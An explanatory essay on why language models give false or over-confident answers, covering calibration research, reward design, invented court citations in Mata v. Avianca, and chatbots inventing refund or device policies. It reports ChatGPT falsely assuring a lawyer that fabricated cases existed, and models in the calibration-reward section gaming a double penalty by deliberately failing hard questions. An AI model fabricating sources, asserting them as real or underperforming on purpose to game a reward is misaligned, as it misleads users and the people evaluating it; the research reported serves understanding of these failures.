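Models also give false answers when they know the fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers took general-knowledge questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected six answers to each, one by taking the most likely token at each step and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A model counted as knowing the fact if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if none were. The remaining questions, fewer than 6%, were set aside. By this test, each model knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

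The team then put the known questions into different prompts. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and others described a student who needed only a passing grade on a test. A further group resembled ordinary requests, and human raters judged these prompts neutral. The models got between about 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, prompt and collection. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

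Some of these errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the change of wording. The knowledge test showed the model three worked examples before each question, while the other prompts showed it only one. The errors are real either way, but the figure of 4% to 14% does not isolate the effect of wording.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
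- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups

The cut-off for each measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. "High certainty" therefore means that an answer looks more like the model's right answers than its wrong ones, not that it reaches a fixed level such as 90%.

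Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions had high certainty. With the ordinary-sounding prompts, the base models got roughly 4% to 11% of known questions wrong, so confident errors made up roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions that a model can answer. These errors are uncommon, but a user can't spot them from the model's certainty.

High-certainty errors are also more likely than other errors to return when the prompt is reworded. For Llama on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of its errors of the same size. (Overlap is the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either.) So these errors aren't just noise, though most of them appeared under only one of the two prompts. Different models also tend to fail on different questions. Even among questions that two models both knew,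 their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so a list of one model's failures is a poor guide to another's.

Steering, which pushes a model's internal state towards the one that accompanies right answers, provided a check on the labels. If a model has the fact, steering should sometimes produce the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions labelled known, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions labelled unknown. The difference supports the distinction, although at least three quarters of the errors on known questions remained.

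Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors. This is partly true by definition, since these methods don't act when certainty is high. *Probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers, lost less of their accuracy on these errors. Internal signals are also the best detectors of errors that persist across many wordings. However, a probe finds a statistical association, so its success does not identify the cause of the error.

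### Training on facts the model doesn't know

If post-training connects recognition to answering, the choice of training examples may matter a great deal. During fine-tuning, a part of post-training, the model learns from example answers that people or other models wrote. Some of these answers contain facts the base model never learned, and a common conjecture was that they teach the model to state things it does not know.

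Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To sort the questions, they asked the model each one with ten different sets of worked examples and took 17 answers per set. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

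The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it picked up the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned few of them and they had done little harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The relationship was close to linear:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, as a share of the training set, and u is the same share for unknown facts. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% if the training set contains only known facts and the model learns them all, and 28.6% if it contains only unknown facts and the model learns them all. Training on unknown facts alone also damaged the model's recall of facts it had known securely. Of the questions it had always got right, it still answered 95.6% correctly if training stopped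 early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. When the model trained on the most secure facts instead, the figures were 98.7% and 98.4%, so long training was not harmful in itself.

The researchers controlled what went into the training set, so this design supports a causal conclusion, but it does not explain why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared three possible explanations: the model learns a habit of answering everything, it runs out of room to store facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones.

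Researchers trained models on invented facts, varying the number of facts and the kind of name. When the names resembled real ones, such as the made-up city "Bergadena", the models forgot facts about real places, and they forgot much more as the number of new facts grew. When the names were random codes, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Limited capacity or a general habit of answering should have caused forgetting in both cases, so the result favours interference between facts about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) had earlier reported a consistent finding, that models that have learned new facts give the new answers higher probabilities even in unrelated contexts.

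Kaplan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to train only the model's attention layers. The other was *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities that an earlier copy of itself gives. The results below are for the smallest model. The last column covers questions it answered reliably before training.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
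|---|---|---|
| Whole model, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, known and new facts | Within 1.5 points of the first row | About 91% |
| Whole model, known facts only | None in the training set | 95.8% |

The effect was smaller on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and replies. With ordinary training, final accuracy was 7.4 percentage points below the best in any run, but only 2.6 points below the base model. With self-distillation, final accuracy was 3.1 points above the base model.

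Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Their evidence against a habit of answering therefore covers only forgotten facts, and such a habit might still explain guesses about people the model never knew. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) addresses that possibility more directly. The team split each training answer into separate claims, asked the base model five questions about each claim, and took two answers to each question. Another model then rewrote the training answers to remove claims that the base model could not recall consistently, which left about 79% of the factual claims. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on either the original or the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

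| Result for 500 biographies | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (calculated from the shares) | About 9,000 | About 2,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Overall, the model made half as many supported claims and less than a quarter as many unsupported ones. For the people it did write about, it still averaged about ten supported claims, while the average number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Some of that fall must come from selection, because almost all the people it refused to write about were people the ordinarily trained model had hallucinated about.

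We also can't credit the whole change to removing unfamiliar facts, because the fine-tuned model was trained on some refusals too. When too little of an answer was left, the rewriting model could replace it with a refusal. An older method, which deletes claims to which the base model assigns low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with only three refusals. So removing doubtful claims seems to help by itself, but the large rise in refusals may depend on including refusals in the training data. Becker and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a separate test, using training sets that differed only in their share of known claims.

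The models in the 2026 experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial assistant in any of these studies, and it is two years old. The few comparisons by size don't show a single trend. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2-billion version, while a Gemma with 27 billion parameters gave wrong answers with certainty similar to, or slightly higher than, that of the 9-billion one. Fewer facts in the training examples should be unfamiliar to a larger model, which might reduce the damage from fine-tuning. Many current assistants can also work through a question in writing or search the web before they reply, which gives them more chances to detect a missing fact, whereas the Anthropic team traced Haiku's refusal of the Batkin question at the first token of its reply.

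## GPT-4 before and after post-training: confidence that does not match accuracy

Post-training can change how sure a model is of its answers. Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show this for GPT-4. OpenAI took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It then grouped the options by probability and checked what share of each group was correct. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after, about ten times as large.

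That figure covers all four options for each question, not just the model's top choice. If a model overstates the probability of its top choice by 15 percentage points and understates the other three by 5 points each, the average gap is 7.5 points. So the gap for the answers a user would see may have been about twice the published number.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge in post-training. It did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exams before and after, and it did much better afterwards on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids tempting falsehoods. OpenAI did not publish its training method, so we can't tell from the plots which part of post-training made GPT-4's confidence match its accuracy less well. The second plot is labelled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly.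 Preference training therefore seems the most likely cause, but OpenAI did not test its effect separately.

### Expected calibration error

The gap in these plots is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

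In this example the model is over-confident in both bins, but ECE counts over-confidence and under-confidence the same way. If 80 of the second hundred answers had been right, the model would have been over-confident in the first bin and under-confident in the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 75%, but its ECE would be 0.20. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

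A model that reports 60% confidence for every answer has a low ECE if 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, which measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

How well confidence matches accuracy also varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers with a similar probability.

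### Three things called confidence

OpenAI's plots use token probabilities, but most users see only the wording of the answer and, if they ask how confident the model is, a percentage.

| Kind of confidence | How researchers measure it | A common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | They read the probability of the option letter, or average the probabilities of the tokens in a written answer | After written reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats a choice the model has already made |
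| Stated percentage | They ask the model for a number along with its answer | Models favour a few round numbers |
| Wording | They sort phrases such as "I'm certain" and "perhaps" into assured and hedged | Most answers contain neither |

A model could give option B a token probability of 97%, state 80% confidence when asked, and write "The answer is B" without qualification. Each expresses confidence in the same answer, and any of them may differ from the model's accuracy.

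In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared two of these measures in a small model that they had trained to reason before answering. The model got 63% of the questions right. Both measures were badly over-confident, with an ECE of 0.36 for its token probabilities and 0.37 for its stated percentages. But the token probabilities still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, while the stated percentages did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

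However, Damani and colleagues cite earlier work by Tian and colleagues, which found that in models trained on human preferences, the models' stated numerical confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express certainty in words. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the models to express how certain they were. On average, 20% of the answers contained assured wording and 14% contained hedges. The assured answers were right more often than the hedged ones (53% against 32%, where random guessing would give 25%), but nearly half of the assured answers were wrong.

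### Raters and reward models prefer assured answers

Zhou and colleagues also looked for hedges in several public datasets in which human raters had chosen between two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Assured phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so these raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked emphatic certainty. The differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

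Researchers can run a cleaner test on a reward model, because they can change the stated confidence without changing the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and attached a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the original data marked that response as the worse of two. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, they chose the worse one much more often than before.

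Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with words. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and scored them with five reward models, most of them close to the best available. All five scored flat wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when a sensible reward model would do the opposite. When the hedge was added to the right answer, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Newer reward models therefore still push assistants towards sounding certain.

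To connect the reward model's bias to the assistant's over-confidence, Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. Stated confidence was fairly spread out before training and bunched at the top of the scale afterwards. They then trained the reward model further to give higher scores to high confidence on better responses and to low confidence on worse ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the corrected reward model had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

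In a control run, Leng and colleagues kept the prompts that asked for confidence but used the original reward model, and calibration was worse than with the corrected one. This is the best evidence here that the reward model's preference causes some of the over-confidence. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4's change had the same cause, particularly since Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence and OpenAI measured token probabilities.

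### Rewards that count only right answers

Developers train many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on questions that a program can mark. The usual reward, like most benchmark scores, gives full credit for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so a model isn't penalized for giving 100% confidence every time.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack evidence. They then tested the effects of training on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

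| Model | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The abstract's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is true only outside the training task. On HotpotQA, the training task, correctness-only training lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, probably only because more of the model's answers were right. The trained model seems to have reported near-certainty about everything. With 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be exactly 0.37 on HotpotQA, where it got 63.0% right, and 0.46 on the other tests, where it got 53.9% right. Both values match the table.

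This comparison is weakened by a difference in practice: the correctness-only model was asked to state its confidence only at test time, while the other model had done so throughout training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, avoid this problem. They trained three models, each with at most about 4 billion parameters, under eight different rewards and asked for a confidence value under every one. Correctness-only training generally produced the most over-confident models, except for one model on one maths collection, where many answers were in an invalid format.

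### Imitation of confident prose

People who write reference books and news articles rarely attach a probability to each sentence, so a model that imitates them might learn to sound certain. The evidence for this is weaker and depends on the measure used.

GPT-4's token probabilities were best calibrated before post-training, so learning to imitate human text evidently didn't harm them. The wording of models' answers doesn't fit the theory that imitation causes over-confidence well either. When Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, the base models produced more hedges than confident phrases, and the versions trained on human preferences did the reverse.

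Stated percentages fit the imitation explanation better. Damani and colleagues' base model got 39.7% of its HotpotQA answers right and was already heavily over-confident before they trained it, with an ECE of 0.53. It might have learned to write high numbers from its training text. But none of these comparisons isolates imitation, because the stages of training differ in many ways. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text with hedges added where the writers had good reason for doubt.

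### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, the last row of the table above, subtracts a penalty for misjudged confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81.

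If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the average score is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

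The second property matters because a model can achieve perfect calibration by deliberately giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the formula, this earns 0, which is less than the average score for an honest attempt with any chance p of success. But if the penalty counted double, honest attempts would average p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model would score better on hard questions by failing deliberately.

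Tan and colleagues found that models learn to cheat in this way. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
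| Brier penalty only | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some models in these experiments ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues' version caused almost no loss, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues also prove that sound rewards of this type amount to combining Kalai and colleagues' proposed penalties for wrong answers across a range of confidence thresholds.

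An independent team has confirmed the main result, though only in small models. The original experiments also show that the reward matters more than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the calibration-trained model from writing this analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far better than the correctness-only model's.

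Calibration transferred less well to unfamiliar questions. The ECE on the six other tests was 0.21, less than half the figure for correctness-only training but still large. When the team sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

A later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), notes that reinforcement learning can only reward the confidence levels a model produces, which is an obstacle when the model nearly always states similar numbers. The paper's remedy is to first use supervised training, with confidence targets derived from the model's own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Damani and colleagues had also tried a supervised warm-up, on maths. It gave their best calibration, but accuracy on unrelated tests fell to 43.8%,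 compared with 50.9% for the calibration reward alone, so the design of the warm-up seems to matter.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Recent evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models than in chat models. The reasoning models also rounded their confidence less often, with multiples of five making up 61.1% of their stated percentages, compared with 91.4% for the chat models. But on a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, over-confidence grew as the questions got harder.

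Other experiments test the effect of making one model reason for longer, rather than comparing two types of model. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites one by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more over-confident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that long reasoning can cause over-confidence, but I give their result little weight because they used only 47 trick questions. They also report an ECE of 0.015 for the longest reasoning and average confidence more than 25 points above accuracy, which can't both be right because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

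The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of MSP, a score normally computed from token probabilities. In one model, the ECE of MSP on visual maths problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of another measure, agreement between repeated samples, in all 16 comparisons. This makes sense if the written reasoning determines the answer, because the final tokens then have a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound, while a new sample can contain different reasoning and reach a different answer.

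*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence afterwards as two different quantities. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, but afterwards it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is correct. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts should give 50% beforehand, but it might reasonably give 90% after one attempt and 10% after another.

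I think longer reasoning can improve a model's accuracy and give it more to base its confidence on, but doesn't by itself make its confidence match its accuracy. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness reasoned before every answer and still seems to have reported certainty each time.

### What users do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to an assistant's wording by asking 25 participants trivia questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the beginning of an answer from an assistant called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" about 90% of the time, so an assistant can mislead people without claiming to be certain.

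New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with feedback. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When answers were always worded confidently if right and hedged if wrong, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For two other groups, the team put five misleading answers into the first 20 rounds.

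| Misleading answers | Right choices in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with assured wording | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging did more harm at first, but people recovered from it once Marvin's wording became reliable. They did not fully recover from false assurance, and they also began to trust some hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small, all the participants were in the United States, and few people could answer the questions alone. Someone who knows the subject would probably rely less on wording.

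If an assistant puts a warning on every answer, the warnings don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so if all of them had begun with "I'm not sure", a participant would have scored zero by either looking up every answer or relying on every answer. Blanket hedging is also a risk of post-training, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that its models could end up "excessively hedging" on harmless requests.

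The same fault appears in numerical forecasts. In a comment on the LessWrong post *are language models good at making predictions*, the writer Gwern complained that GPT-4's forecasts in one study clustered around 60%, as if training had made the model "mealy-mouthed". GPT-4's average Brier score in that study was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for human forecasters. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

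Hedges are useful only if they appear mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong, and a chat model's own confidence can partly identify those answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 0.85 for GPT-4o on short trivia questions. A developer could use it to decide which answers get a warning, although at those levels some wrong answers would still go out without one.

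## Invented court cases, references and company policies

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but his firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". In March 2023 a colleague signed and filed the resulting brief without looking up any of the decisions it cited, and several of them did not exist.

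Castel (2023), the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, described the chat in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so in general terms, without naming a case. He then asked for "case law in support", for "specific holdings" and for "more cases". These requests assumed that suitable cases existed, and ChatGPT supplied some, though the best answer might have been that it didn't know of any. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them, and that Mata had cited no existing decision in support of his argument.

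Schwartz and his colleagues eventually admitted that six decisions were invented. The best known is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It names three real judges, though one sits on a different court. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking, and stops without a conclusion.

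Some of the decisions that *Varghese* cites don't exist. Two have the names of real cases but false details. Others have the right name and the right place in the law reports, but don't contain the words that *Varghese* quotes or don't support its point. For example, *Begier v. I.R.S.* is a real Supreme Court decision, but it doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule that *Varghese* cites it for.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real too. Someone also asked it to show the court's opinion. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, the reply began "Certainly!" and ended "I hope that helps!"

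Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he had asked these questions, and Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. The answers were useless as a check because ChatGPT produced them from the same internal numbers as the cases, with no catalogue to consult. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

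### Why references are easy to invent

American case citations have a fixed form. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Castel looked up what was at the locations ChatGPT had given.

| Invented decision | Real decision at that place | What the invented citation got right about it |
|---|---|---|
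| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) | Year |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999) | Year |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012) | Year, court and first page |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) | Year, court and first page |

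ChatGPT had evidently learned a good deal about how citations work, including which volumes belong to which years. In two of the four, everything except the name matches a real decision. In the two citations with real names and false details, ChatGPT kept the volume number and changed the series. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT placed it at 516 F.3d 1237. The real *In re BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT placed it at 330 B.R. 466. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since there are hundreds of volume numbers to choose from. The model seems to have kept fragments of real citations and filled in the rest.

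A language model writes a citation the way it writes any other text, by choosing tokens that are likely given what comes before them. After "925 F.3d", many page numbers are plausible, and so is "2019". No step in this process checks whether the whole combination exists, but a citation is of little use unless all its parts belong together. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of five parts right, only 59% of its citations would be entirely correct (0.9⁵).

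Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who collects such cases, gives a similar explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He says legal citations always have the same format, which a model can easily imitate. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a cited case exists is to look it up. Missing knowledge probably contributes too, because most decisions appear in far fewer documents than famous ones do.

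Language models also invent references to scientific work. In June 2025 Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, checked 18 of the 46 references in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a book from the academic publisher Springer Nature. Two thirds of those 18 either did not exist or contained substantial errors. Three researchers whose work the book claimed to cite confirmed problems with those references, and the publisher later retracted the book. The author did not say whether he had used a language model. The evidence that he did is the pattern of errors, since careless people also garble references but rarely make up whole papers.

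### After the first sanctions

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that the story of *Mata* would "hopefully inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

By then Charlotin had started a public database of court decisions about invented material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Stanford CIS) reports that it had grown to an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. The total is now 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Quarterly numbers have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November.

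Late reporting may explain some of this fall. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, noted that the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October. The database has since gained 150 cases, but it lists only 117 for the fourth quarter so far. At least 33 of the additions must therefore belong to earlier quarters, and the third-quarter figure will probably rise further.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which is plausible, but his database can't test it. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few involving unconfirmed allegations of AI use. A false citation reaches the list only if someone files a model's output without checking it, the error is caught, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count could fall because models invent fewer cases, because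 lawyers check more, or because judges have stopped remarking on it. If twice as many people used models for legal research and the models invented cases half as often, the count would stay the same.

The count is still good evidence that the problem continued after the first warnings, and it is a minimum, since nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. It is hard to tell from the data which model is worst, because most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the tool. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it is also very widely used. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

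Fines give lawyers a reason to check citations but don't change the model, and some lawyers have submitted false citations again in the same dispute. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file. He had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. His client lost by default judgment, and in October 2026 the court awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the citations.

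In Louisiana, a clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. According to The Straits Times, the judge found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Asking for a correction didn't give the model the text of the decisions, so it could easily replace one plausible quotation with another.

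### Company policies that did not exist

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund expects a rule with a time limit and a procedure, and the chatbot can produce one even if the company has no such rule. Because the answer comes from the company, the customer has even less reason to doubt it than a lawyer reading a citation does.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held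 that a customer had no reason to check one part of the company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt* may not involve hallucination by a language model, although people often cite it as an example. The tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it some weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may have been an older kind of program with a badly written answer. The case shows that a company can be held liable for its chatbot's false statement, at least in that tribunal, but it is much weaker evidence about why the statement was false.

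In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam", an AI support bot, replied that this was expected because a subscription covered only one device. There was no such policy. Users posted the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected it. One of Cursor's founders apologised and said that a change meant to improve login security had probably caused the logouts.

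A one-device rule would have explained the user's real problem well, and many software companies have such rules. A human agent without the relevant information might have guessed the same thing, but would probably have asked a colleague before announcing a new policy. Cursor refunded the user and said it would label AI replies to support emails. Labels give customers a reason to doubt an answer, but don't make the bot less likely to invent one.

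### What search and retrieval can fix

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in a document collection or on the web and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. If the developer allows only citations to documents that the search returned, a non-existent case like *Varghese* can't appear as a source. If Air Canada's chatbot had worked this way, its input would at least have included the right policy.

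That might not have been enough, because the chatbot's answer to Moffatt linked to the airline's bereavement page, which contradicted the answer. Retrieval can guarantee that a source exists, but the model still has to report its contents correctly.

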